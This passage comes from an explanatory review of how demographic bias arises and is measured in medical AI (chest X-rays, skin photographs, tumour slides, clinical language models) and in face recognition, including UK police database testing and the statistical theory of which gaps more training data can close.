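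Suppose, for example, that a model gives every patient either an 80% or a 20% chance of being healthy and clears those with the higher figure. These figures are exactly right in two groups of 100. In the younger group, 50 people get the higher figure, so 50 are ill in total and the model clears 10 of them, or 20%. In the older group, only 25 get the higher figure, so 65 are ill and the model clears 5, or 8%. The younger group also has fewer false alarms, with 10 among its 50 healthy people compared with 15 among 35 in the older group. An auditor would find the younger group "underdiagnosed", even though the model is perfectly calibrated for both.

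Bernhardt and colleagues also object to the labels. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suspected that doctors already underdiagnose some groups and that models amplify the error, but they took their test labels from the same records as their training labels. Suppose 100 Black patients are ill and doctors record 20 of them as healthy. If a model repeats those 20 errors, the test will count them as correct answers, and if it detects the disease, the test will count 20 false alarms. The test can therefore make a biased model look fair and a fair one look biased. Changing the cut-off or reweighting the data can correct for differences in age or disease rates, but Bernhardt and colleagues argue that only new labels can correct for biased ones. A second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022), appeared alongside theirs.

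Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) tested the first objection in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*. They chose a cut-off at which the model wrongly cleared 20% of all ill patients. Among Black patients, the rate was about 23% at Stanford and 25% in Boston. When they redrew the test sets so that racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same disease rates, the rate moved close to 20% for every group. But the models still detected less pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in Black patients in both collections. At Stanford the AUC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, was also lower, so changing the cut-off alone would not fix the gap.

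Redrawing the test set doesn't change which patients come to a hospital, so with a single cut-off the Boston model would still have cleared a quarter of its ill Black patients. The result mainly affects the choice of remedy, because a hospital could reduce that figure without new training data, although it would then have more false alarms.

Two members of the original audit team, Haoran Zhang and Marzyeh Ghassemi, then helped to check the labels, which software had produced from radiologists' written reports. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how such programs have trouble with phrases like "no evidence of pneumonia" and "cannot exclude effusion". In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues had a radiologist read 1,200 Boston reports that the software had marked "no finding", and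 the radiologist agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. The labels' accuracy did not differ significantly by race or sex, but it was lowest for patients over 80, for whom the model also performed worst.

The software's mistakes are therefore a poor explanation for the gap between Black and white patients. The radiologist read the reports and not the X-rays, so that review doesn't settle whether doctors missed more disease in Black patients. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant difference between Black and white patients in AUC or calibration, which fits the view that much of the "no finding" gap comes from applying one cut-off to different populations.

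### Later chest X-ray audits

Newer models show similar gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* audited models trained on X-rays paired with written reports instead of a fixed list of labels. In the Boston data, underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20 percentage points. A racial gap is hard to interpret when age differences are this large, unless the auditor compares people of similar age.

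The direction of the error also depends on the disease. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to detect enlarged hearts in the Stanford images. The model was more likely to flag Black patients than white patients, whether or not they had the condition. It caught 60% of cases in Black patients and 43% in white patients. Among patients without the condition, it correctly cleared 89% of Black patients and 94% of white patients. The AUC was almost the same for both groups, at 0.86 and 0.85.

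Bissoto and colleagues then used a clustering program to sort the test images into 15 groups, based on the images' features and the model's own predictions. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, a wider spread than across groups defined by race, sex, age or other recorded characteristics. Many of the clusters corresponded to the angle of the X-ray or to devices such as pacemakers, and almost none to race. The comparison is a little unfair, because a program that sorts by prediction will tend to group the model's mistakes together. In the least accurate cluster, the model classified nearly everyone as ill. Still, a developer who recruited patients by race alone could fail to fix the problem with pacemaker images.

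### Models that can identify a patient's race

Radiologists generally assume that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict self-reported race from images and also tested them at other hospitals. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

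The researchers found no obvious clue that explained how the models predicted race from medical images. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, disease labels reached at most 0.61, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Accuracy for Black patients stayed around 0.95 after the researchers removed information about bone density, and in most cases one ninth of the image worked nearly as well as the whole.

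Results vary by type of scan. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasound, but predicted race less accurately and did not transfer well between institutions. The experiments suggested that these models were detecting other characteristics that differ between racial groups. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, report that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, so deleting the race column from a patient's record doesn't guarantee that a model can't infer race.

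A model that can detect race could use it as a shortcut. If doctors at one hospital recorded a disease less often in Black patients, a model trained there could lower its error by giving every Black patient a lower score, and a radiologist looking at the same images would not see why. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) looked for signs of this in *Reading Race*, an early version of the Gichoya paper. They replaced the last layer of a network trained to detect disease, then trained only the new layer to predict race. It reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients, which they took as evidence that the disease model had learned to recognise race.

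But a network can contain information that its diagnosis ignores. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Imagine a network with two features, one that tracks cloudiness in the lungs and one that differs by race:

disease score = 2 × cloudiness + 0 × race-related feature

Someone could train a new last layer to predict race almost perfectly from the second feature. But changing that feature would never change the disease score, because the feature's weight in the score is zero.

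Glocker and colleagues showed that a high score on the frozen-network test doesn't prove a disease model uses race in diagnosis. On the Stanford images, a disease model identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, and one trained only on white patients reached 0.79. A network trained on everyday photographs and no X-rays also reached 0.78, and even one with random weights reached 0.67. The photograph network can't have learned to use race in diagnosis, yet it scored about as well as the disease models.

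They then examined whether the features that separated ill from healthy patients also separated racial groups. They found no strong evidence of this overall, but the scores for pleural effusion were shifted for Black patients, and this was also the disease for which the performance gap remained. Their methods could have missed weak links. A model that doesn't use race as a shortcut can still be unfair, because it could read some patients' images less accurately. Removing racial information also has limits, because models that look fairer at one hospital may not stay so at another.

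### Skin disease on light and dark skin

Skin colour is visible in a photograph, so a model could fail on dark skin simply because its training data included too few images of it. To test this, Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues assembled Diverse Dermatology Images, a set of 656 photographs of skin lesions that biopsies had shown to be cancerous or not. They grouped the photographs into light, medium and dark skin using the Fitzpatrick scale, a dermatological scale based on how skin reacts to sun.

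*Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), an early version of their paper, reports that three existing models did worse on these images than on their original test sets. All three also did worse on dark skin than on light. DeepDerm, one of the three, had an AUC of 0.61 on light skin and 0.50 on dark skin, which is no better than guessing. Some of DeepDerm's training images came from the same sites as the new photographs, so unfamiliar cameras or clinics are an unlikely explanation.

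In the final version, published in 2022, Daneshjou and colleagues fine-tuned models on the diverse images, which means they continued training them on new examples. This closed the performance gap between light and dark skin. The result is some of the clearest evidence in medical imaging that additional data can remove a gap, but the new images differed from the old ones in more than skin colour, since they also included uncommon diseases and had biopsy-confirmed labels. The test photographs came from the same collection as the new training images, so the result doesn't establish that the gap would stay closed at another clinic.

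Dermatologists often label training images by eye, and those in the study also did worse on dark skin. More photographs labelled by eye would contain the same errors, so developers would need biopsy results as well as more patients.

The mix of diseases may affect accuracy more than skin colour does. One of the three models, ModelDerm, did equally well on light and dark skin when the test included only common diseases. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) used the same photographs and found only a small effect of skin tone. It raises the question of whether poor results in new settings come mainly from a different mix of diseases, as Rikhye and colleagues had found for a commercial skin-photograph system. If so, a developer who collected many pictures of common conditions on dark skin would leave much of the problem unsolved.

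### Tumour slides

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, and researchers train models on scans of these slides. Many of the scans come from The Cancer Genome Atlas, in which about four fifths of patients are white. In *Demographic bias in misdiagnosis by computational pathology models* (2024), Vaidya, Chen and colleagues tested such models on three tasks. With common training methods, the AUC differed between white and Black patients by 3.0 percentage points for distinguishing types of breast cancer, 10.9 for types of lung cancer, and 16.0 for predicting a mutation in the gene *IDH1* from slides of brain tumours.

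Vaidya and colleagues narrowed the gaps by replacing the part of the model that turns an image into features with foundation models trained on large collections of unlabelled tissue slides. This helped more than applying established bias-correction methods to weaker models, but some of the gap remained. Results for a group can therefore improve without more labelled cases from that group if the model extracts better features from the slides.

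In *Contrastive learning enhances fairness in pathology artificial intelligence systems* (2025), Lin, Tsai and colleagues looked for demographic disparities in AI diagnosis across 20 types of cancer. They found differences between groups, including groups defined by age and sex, in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. Training models to emphasise differences between cancers and play down differences between groups of patients removed about 88% of the disparities. Unequal sample sizes were not the only cause, because some of the original gaps appeared even where groups had similar numbers of patients.

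### Language models given the same case with a different patient

The chest X-ray dispute is hard to settle because researchers can't change a patient's race and keep the X-ray the same. With a language model, they can write one case, change only the patient's stated race, and compare the answers. Differences in age, disease rates or diagnostic labels then can't explain different answers. Answers also vary by chance, so a good test needs many of them.

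In 2023, Omiye and colleagues asked four chatbots questions about race and medicine, and all four sometimes repeated discredited ideas, including race adjustments for kidney and lung function like those described above. In 2024, Zack and colleagues reported that GPT-4's treatment plans varied with a patient's race and gender.

*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025) describes a later, much larger test. Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half invented. Each case appeared in 32 versions with the same clinical details. One version had no social description, and the other 31 described the patient as, for example, Black, homeless or rich. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers, or about six from each model for each version of each case.

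The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often when patients were labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ than when the same patients had no label. The largest effects did not concern race. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate. The models also recommended more CT and MRI scans for patients described as rich.

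The models thus often recommended more care for Black patients. Extra care can do harm, since an unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks. A smaller study of psychiatric cases found errors in the other direction. Bouguettaya, Stuart and Aboujaoude (2025) gave four models ten cases with the patient's race stated, implied or left out. The diagnoses changed little, but the models often recommended worse treatment when the patient was African American. Some left out medication for attention deficit disorder, for example. Google's Gemini showed the least bias and a medical model called NewMes-15 the most. Ten cases are too few for a reliable ranking, but the differences suggest that bias depends partly on how developers build and train a model.

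Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies, so the effect sizes don't show how current systems behave. Finding out whether a newer model behaves differently requires running the same paired cases on it. More medical records from Black patients would not necessarily correct a biased model if those records reflect unequal treatment.

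## Tests of face recognition in laboratories and police use

Auditors of chest X-ray models often can't tell whether the diagnosis they test against is right. Face recognition is easier to audit, because researchers usually know whether two photographs show the same person. They have found large racial gaps in older systems and much smaller ones in the best recent systems. The size of the gap also depends on a setting the user chooses.

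### Classifying, verifying and searching

Classification software assigns a face to a category, such as male or female, without identifying anyone. Verification software compares two photographs to check a claimed identity (one to one), as a phone does before it unlocks. Identification software searches a database for the person in a photograph (one to many). Police in England and Wales use identification software, according to the UK government guide *Police use of facial recognition*.

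Verification and identification programs turn each face into a list of numbers and calculate how similar two lists are. The user sets a threshold, and any pair of photographs that scores above it counts as a match. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches, in which the program links two different people, but more misses, in which it fails to link two photographs of the same person. A false match can let a stranger unlock a phone or make an innocent person a suspect in a police search.

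### Gender Shades and its re-audit

The best-known audit in this field, *Gender Shades* (2018), tested how accurately commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii classified faces as male or female. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran the programs on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but about 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women.

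The audit named the companies publicly. In August 2018, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini used the same photographs to test newer versions of the companies' programs, as well as programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, re-audit |
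|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had improved a lot, and Amazon and Kairos, which were new to the audit, did worse than any of them. This suggests that publicity mattered, although nobody knows how much Amazon and Kairos had improved over the same period. The results don't show how much of the improvement came from better data. Microsoft said it had broadened its training data and improved the classifier. The re-audit reused the original photographs, so it also can't show how well the new versions worked on other faces.

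Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) urged caution in drawing conclusions from studies of gender classification. A program that mistakes a woman for a man might still match two photographs of her correctly, so classification error rates don't measure how often police searches go wrong.

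### NIST's tests of matching

In a 2019 study of demographic effects, NIST tested 189 face-matching programs on about 18 million photographs of 8 million people. In one-to-one comparisons, many programs made 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. Rates of missed matches varied much less between groups, often by less than a factor of three. Most programs had some gap in error rates between groups, but its size depended on the program, how it was used and the data.

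Most programs made more false matches among East Asian faces than among Eastern European ones. Several programs from developers in China did not, and had low false match rates for East Asians. East Asian faces are therefore not inherently harder for software to tell apart. The most likely explanation is that Chinese developers trained their programs on many more East Asian faces. But NIST did not examine the training data, and the programs may have differed in other ways. Researchers can test this explanation more directly by training programs on rebalanced sets of faces.

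NIST has kept testing new programs. Its page *FRTE Demographics*, with tables from March 2025, compares false match rates across 50 groups defined by region of birth, age and sex. For each program, NIST sets one similarity threshold for all groups, at which 3 in 100,000 comparisons between different people produce a false match overall. If a program gives higher similarity scores to pairs of unrelated people in one group than in another, the first group will have a higher false match rate. NIST lists a shortage of that group's faces in the training data as one possible cause.

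Misses often have a different cause. NIST points out that a camera can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and that a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or short people at an angle. As with pulse oximeters, more training data can't fully correct this, because a badly underexposed photograph lacks some of the detail the program needs.

Small differences in one-to-one comparisons can become large in a search. Suppose a database contains 10,000 people of the same sex, age and origin as the person police are looking for, who is not in it. If each comparison has a 3 in 100,000 chance of a false match, the chance of at least one is

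1 − 0.99997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

With only 1,000 such people in the database, the chance would be 3%. A group that police arrest more often will have more faces in a police database, so its members can get more false matches even from a program that treats every pair of faces equally well. (Some search programs don't work as a series of separate comparisons, so this calculation doesn't fit them all.)

The best programs have greatly narrowed the gaps. In 2022 the French company Idemia announced that one of its programs had nearly identical false match rates across groups in NIST's test, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. Slides by NIST's Patrick Grother show large gains in accuracy by one American developer between 2017 and 2026, and list the continued use of old programs as a risk, of which the UK police database is an example.

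### The UK Police National Database

British police can compare an image of an unknown suspect, for example from a doorbell camera, with about 19 million photographs of people in custody. They run about 25,000 of these "retrospective" searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test it commissioned. In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the search program, which comes from the German company Cognitec.

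The laboratory used photographs of 401 actors, extras and police cadets. It searched for these people in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the same person. In 3,914 it did not, so any match above the threshold was false.

With no threshold, the program ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold, it also returns someone when the right person isn't in the database. The table shows the results as the laboratory lowered the threshold.

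| Threshold | Right person found | False match, Black women | False match, Black men | False match, Asian people | False match, white people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 18.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 43.7% | 11.6% |

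At a match threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women produced false matches about 100 times as often as searches for white women (9.9% against 0.1%). The exact ratio is very uncertain, because the test included only 60 Black women and almost no white women had a false match, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Skin colour alone can't explain the difference, because the rate for Black men was low. At 0.90, the program produced no false matches but missed 17% of Black men, compared with 1% of Asian men.

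Part of the gap comes from using one threshold for everyone. At a threshold of 0.85, the program found 98.0% of Black women and made false matches in 1.2% of searches. At 0.75, it found 99.3% of white men and made false matches in 1.6%. Separate thresholds could make the false match rates similar without new training data, although the program would still miss Black women about three times as often as white men. But police would have to guess the race and sex of an unknown person before each search, and if they guessed wrong, they would use the wrong threshold.

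The test can't show how often the program makes false matches in practice, because the real database is larger and has a different mix of people. If its 19 million photographs had the same mix as recent arrests, about 13 million would show white men and 190,000 Black women. That is more than 400 times as many white men as in the test, but only about six times as many Black women. White men would have far more lookalikes in the real database, so the gap in false matches between the two groups could be much smaller there.

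The people police search for also affect who gets wrongly matched. The laboratory estimated false matches at a threshold of 0.70, assuming that searches followed the pattern of arrests but the database stayed balanced. White men would be about 69% of the people searched for and 29% of the top false matches, while Black women would be 1% of the people searched for and 9% of the top false matches. Black women would get far more false matches relative to their share of searches, but white men would still get more in total.

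### The dispute over the police threshold

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for a potential match to reduce the bias. The share of searches that returned a potential match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the council reversed the change a month later.

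In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. Matches fell much more in practice, probably because some of the lost matches would have been false and because genuine matches score lower when the suspect's image is blurred or badly lit. A higher threshold therefore loses more correct matches when police work from poor images than it did in the test.

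The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold police now use. The Home Office says that at that threshold the program finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reached that rate, and they also produced large gaps between groups in false matches.

The data protection regulator, the ICO, had not known about the bias either, which its deputy commissioner called "disappointing" in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police database ran version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when version 5.9 was available, and that Cognitec says later upgrades significantly reduced bias.

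### The replacement program

The Home Office has bought a new program from Idemia. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports the laboratory's test of it on the same people. Idemia's scores use a different scale. Every correct match scored at least 3,981 and no false match scored above 3,051, so the program made no errors for any group at any threshold between those figures.

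Differences reappeared outside that range but were much smaller than Cognitec's. At a threshold that produced false matches in 2.0% of all searches, the rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women, but the laboratory found no statistically significant differences between groups. At a very high threshold, the program found 95% of people overall, 90.2% of Black women and 98.3% of Asian men.

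The perfect result may not hold in police work. The test photographs were mostly sharp, with large faces, and blurred images would lower the scores of correct matches. The real database is also about a hundred times the size of the test database, so the most similar stranger will usually score higher. Either change could make the scores of strangers and correct matches overlap, and then police would again have to choose between false matches and misses.

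In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office calls the new program "highly accurate and without bias" and says forces can start using it in 2027. The laboratory's results support that description only at some thresholds and with good photographs. The Home Office also plans to require independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, and to create a watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a force from using the technology. Its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes to put the rules and the watchdog into law.

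### Live cameras

Police also use live cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. False matches are rare because these lists are far shorter than the national database. The National Physical Laboratory tested software from the Japanese company NEC in 2023 and found one false match per 6,000 people when the watchlist contained 10,000, Computer Weekly reported. At a threshold of 0.60, accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. At the lower thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, false matches increased and disproportionately affected Black people, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

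The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, uses the 0.60 setting. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the force's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were correct. Another live program, Corsight's Apollo 4, also showed no significant differences between groups at two of the three thresholds considered in the Office of the Policing Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*.

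Reducing false matches does not make a face recognition system fair in every respect. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the force paused its use of live cameras after academics found that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black people than others. This can happen without any false matches if the system misses a smaller share of the Black people on a watchlist. Black suspects would then be more likely to be stopped than other suspects on the same list.

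### From a false match to an arrest

The Home Office relies on trained staff to catch the program's mistakes, and they must compare the photographs themselves and find other evidence before acting on a match. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, the police inspectorate reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a match wasn't evidence, and some did too little further checking. Some staff also searched with blurred images or images containing several faces. Wilding and Boffey found that, by November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but nobody knows how many people police had questioned because of a false match.

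The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States by March 2026. One was that of Porcha Woodruff, a Black woman arrested in Detroit in 2023. Police investigating a carjacking searched with an image from a petrol station's security camera, and the program returned an eight-year-old photograph of Woodruff. Officers put that photograph in a line-up, and the victim picked it out. Police held Woodruff for 11 hours, although she was eight months pregnant and the woman in the security footage was not.

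The line-up that seemed to confirm the match was not an independent check. A search program picks out the people in a database who look most like the suspect, so an innocent person it selects is likely to look familiar to a witness too. Larger databases make this worse because they contain closer lookalikes. A more accurate program might not have returned Woodruff's photograph, but officers could also have prevented the arrest by comparing her with the woman in the footage.

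## Theory: which causes of a gap more data can remove

An audit can measure a gap between groups without showing whether more data would close it. Statistical theory distinguishes between errors that shrink as the training sample grows and errors that stay the same size.

### Errors that shrink and errors that stay

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a model's average error in a group into variance, bias and noise. Variance is the error that depends on which patients happen to be in the training sample. A model trained on different patients would make somewhat different predictions, and these vary more when there are few patients. Bias, in this statistical sense, is the error left after averaging over many such samples, often because the model is too simple to fit the group. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make, because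 its inputs don't fully determine the outcome.

As the number of training examples from a group, *n*, rises, the group's error tends to follow a curve of the form

error ≈ α ÷ nᵝ + δ

As the number of examples, n, grows, the term α ÷ nᵝ shrinks towards zero, but δ, the error from noise and any lasting bias, remains. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.5 for two groups. The first group has 10,000 examples and a δ of 10%, so its error is 11%. The second has 100 examples and a δ of 15%, so its error is 25%. Recruiting 9,900 more people from the second group would cut the gap from 14 percentage points to 5. Recruiting a million people from each group would still leave a gap of 5 points, because δ differs between the groups.

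Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, point out that a shortage of data from a group can increase bias and variance but not noise. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two groups, a model can have equal errors in both only if it gets extra information or does worse than it could for at least one of them.

Lasting bias can arise when a model has to use one rule for everyone. For example, the marker described earlier is associated with 0.09 more BMI points per copy in one population and 0.03 in another. If the marker is equally common in both, a model with a single weight for it will have a weight of about 0.084 when nine tenths of the data come from the first population, and 0.06 when half do. Balancing the data therefore moves error from one population to the other. A model with separate weights could estimate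 both effects correctly, but it would need enough people from each population. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) reports that more representative datasets rarely produced fairer classifiers, and that a more complex model could help when one group was harder to learn.

### Why polygenic scores lose accuracy

Geneticists can estimate how much of a polygenic score's lost accuracy comes from particular causes. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*, derived a formula for relative accuracy, which is the variance a score explains in a target population divided by the variance it explains in the population that supplied the training data. In simplified form,

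relative accuracy ≈ ρ² × (target heritability ÷ training heritability) × L

where ρ is the correlation between the causal variants' effects in the two populations, heritability is the share of a trait's variation that comes from genetic differences, and L depends on linkage disequilibrium and variant frequencies. If ρ is 0.9, heritability is a fifth lower in the target population and L is 0.4, relative accuracy is 0.81 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 26%.

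L is hard to calculate because most causal variants are unknown. Wang and colleagues counted a variant as possibly causal if it was within 100,000 DNA letters of a variant in the score and closely correlated with it. They took the correlations and frequencies from reference genomes for each population. They then set ρ and the heritability ratio to 1, so the formula predicts the relative accuracy if the populations differ only in linkage disequilibrium and variant frequencies. If it predicts a relative accuracy of 40% and the score achieves 25%, those two causes account for 60 of the 75 points lost, or 80%.

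Wang and colleagues applied this formula to scores for eight traits and diseases, built from 313,284 UK Biobank participants of European ancestry. In their summary, the share of the loss explained in people of African ancestry is 70% to 80% for traits like BMI and type 2 diabetes. The individual estimates are uncertain. The diabetes estimate is 82%, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. Two later studies used the same formula on other traits.

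| Study | African ancestry | East Asian | South Asian | Mixed American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 8 traits | 86% | 57% | 37% | not tested |
| Alemu and colleagues, 52 traits | 82% | 34% | 25% | not tested |
| Saunders and colleagues, 5 smoking and drinking traits | 84% | 67% | not tested | 56% |

The figures are the average percentages of the accuracy loss explained by linkage disequilibrium and variant frequencies. The three studies' figures for African ancestry agree closely, but all three used the same formula, so their agreement doesn't test its assumptions. The East Asian figures disagree, and the one from Saunders and colleagues is based on only two traits. In Alemu and colleagues' study, the formula predicted that scores would keep 79% of their accuracy in East Asians, but in UK Biobank they kept 31%. Alemu and colleagues suggest that differences in heritability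 or in the variants' effects are probably the main causes of the loss in both Asian groups. For height in people of African ancestry, adding heritability to the calculation explained nearly all the loss, but for most traits the heritability estimates were too imprecise to use.

Recruiting more Europeans would not improve accuracy in other groups relative to accuracy in Europeans. When Wang and colleagues tripled the European sample in simulations, from 100,000 to 300,000, accuracy rose by the same proportion in every group. For example, a score that explained 6% of the variance in Europeans and 1.5% in another group might explain 12% and 3% with the larger sample, doubling the gap from 4.5 to 9 percentage points.

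### One variant in two populations

A single variant shows which part of the loss better data could recover. Suppose each copy raises a trait by 0.2 standard deviations in both populations. The variant makes up 40% of the copies of its gene in the training population and 10% in the target population. The study measured only a nearby marker, whose squared correlation with the causal variant is 0.9 in the training population and 0.4 in the target. The variance that the marker explains is

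2 × frequency × (1 − frequency) × effect² × squared correlation

For the training population, this is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.04 × 0.9, or 1.73%.

| Variant used in the score | Training population | Target population | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 1.73% | 0.29% | 17% |
| Causal variant | 1.92% | 0.72% | 37.5% |

Measuring the causal variant itself makes the score two and a half times as accurate in the target population. But the accuracy gap between the populations narrows only from 1.44 to 1.20 percentage points, because the variant is rarer in the target population and so explains less of the variation there. *Hidden structure in polygenic scores and the challenge of disentangling ancestry interactions* shows algebraically that a marker has no population-specific distortion when it is the causal variant, but calls it unlikely that researchers could identify every causal variant.

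Wang and colleagues instead assume that a causal variant explains the same share of the variation however common it is, so a rarer variant must have a larger effect per copy. On that assumption, the marker's relative accuracy would be 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or 44%, instead of 17%. When they simulated a weaker link between frequency and effect, their method predicted a relative accuracy about 8.5 points too low for African ancestry. Their formula may therefore overstate how much of the loss comes from linkage disequilibrium and frequencies.

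Saunders and colleagues separated these two causes and found that linkage disequilibrium, which better data can address, usually mattered more. Linkage disequilibrium is more similar across populations in some regions of the genome because DNA there is rarely reshuffled between generations. But even in those regions, they found that variants had only 2.7% of their European accuracy in people of African ancestry, so better markers alone would probably not make these scores accurate.

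### Whether the remaining gap is bias

In the one-variant example, a score that uses the causal variant gives every carrier the right adjustment, whichever population they belong to. It explains less variation in the target population because fewer people there carry the variant, so the difference is hard to call an error.

The answer changes if other variants account for the missing variation. If the trait is equally heritable in both populations, variants that are rare or have smaller effects in the training population must explain more of the variation in the target population. A study that recruited mostly Europeans could easily have missed them. The low accuracy would then result from representation bias, and more data from the target population could improve it. BMI may be such a case, since Lauer and colleagues estimated higher heritability in people of African ancestry than in any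 other group. If the trait is instead less heritable in the target population, even a perfect polygenic score would explain less of the variation there.

Differences in variant frequency can also favour the target population. One variant with a large effect on LDL cholesterol makes up 3% of gene copies in Europeans and 16% in people of African ancestry. Wang and colleagues' cholesterol score had a relative accuracy of 40% in people of African ancestry when it included this variant and 16% when it did not. For the same trait, Alemu and colleagues' formula predicted a loss of accuracy in people of African ancestry more than 30% larger than the loss observed.

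Jones and Glocker argue that every method for measuring or reducing bias depends on assumptions about what causes a difference and on an ethical judgement about which causes are unfair. For example, a hospital might reasonably accept that a variant is rarer in some of its patients but object to buying a score whose developers never looked for the variants that matter more for those patients.

### Noisier inputs

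Suppose a patient's true measurement explains 40% of the variation in an outcome, but the device adds a random error unrelated to the outcome. The reading then explains

40% × variance of the true measurement ÷ (variance of the true measurement + variance of the error)

Suppose the true value of a measurement has a variance of 1 and explains 40% of the variance in an outcome in each of two groups. If the measurement error has a variance of 0.25 in the first group and 1 in the second, the reading explains 32% of the outcome's variance in the first group and 20% in the second. Even an infinite training sample can't raise these limits, because recruiting more patients doesn't make any patient's reading more accurate.

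Better measurement can close this gap. Averaging four independent readings for each patient in the second group would cut the error variance from 1 to 0.25 and raise the figure to 32%. Averaging would not help with a pulse oximeter that reads too high for the same patient every time.

Petersen and colleagues give examples involving sex. Breast tissue obscures part of the chest in an X-ray, which might explain why some disease classifiers trained only on women still did worse for women than for men. Unmeasured causes can also create a gap. If an outcome depends on hormone levels, which fluctuate more in women, a model without hormone measurements may predict it less well for women.

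### Biased labels

Suppose 30% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease in each of two groups, but doctors record 90% of the cases in the first group and 60% in the second. A model trained on those records will estimate the risk as 27% for the first group and 18% for the second.

| Patients from the second group | Learned risk | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 18% | 3.8 points |
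| 10,000 | about 18% | 0.4 points |
| 1,000,000 | about 18% | 0.04 points |

When errors in the recorded outcome are systematic, more data only makes the estimate of the wrong figure more precise, as with the care-management score that predicted cost. Random errors in an outcome such as blood pressure are less harmful, because a larger sample cancels them out if they average zero for patients with the same inputs.

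Label bias can even make extra inputs harmful. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel prove in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) that adding an input can improve predictions of the label but worsen predictions of the true outcome. In the simplest case, among people who are alike on the other inputs, the added input is positively correlated with the label but negatively correlated with the true outcome.

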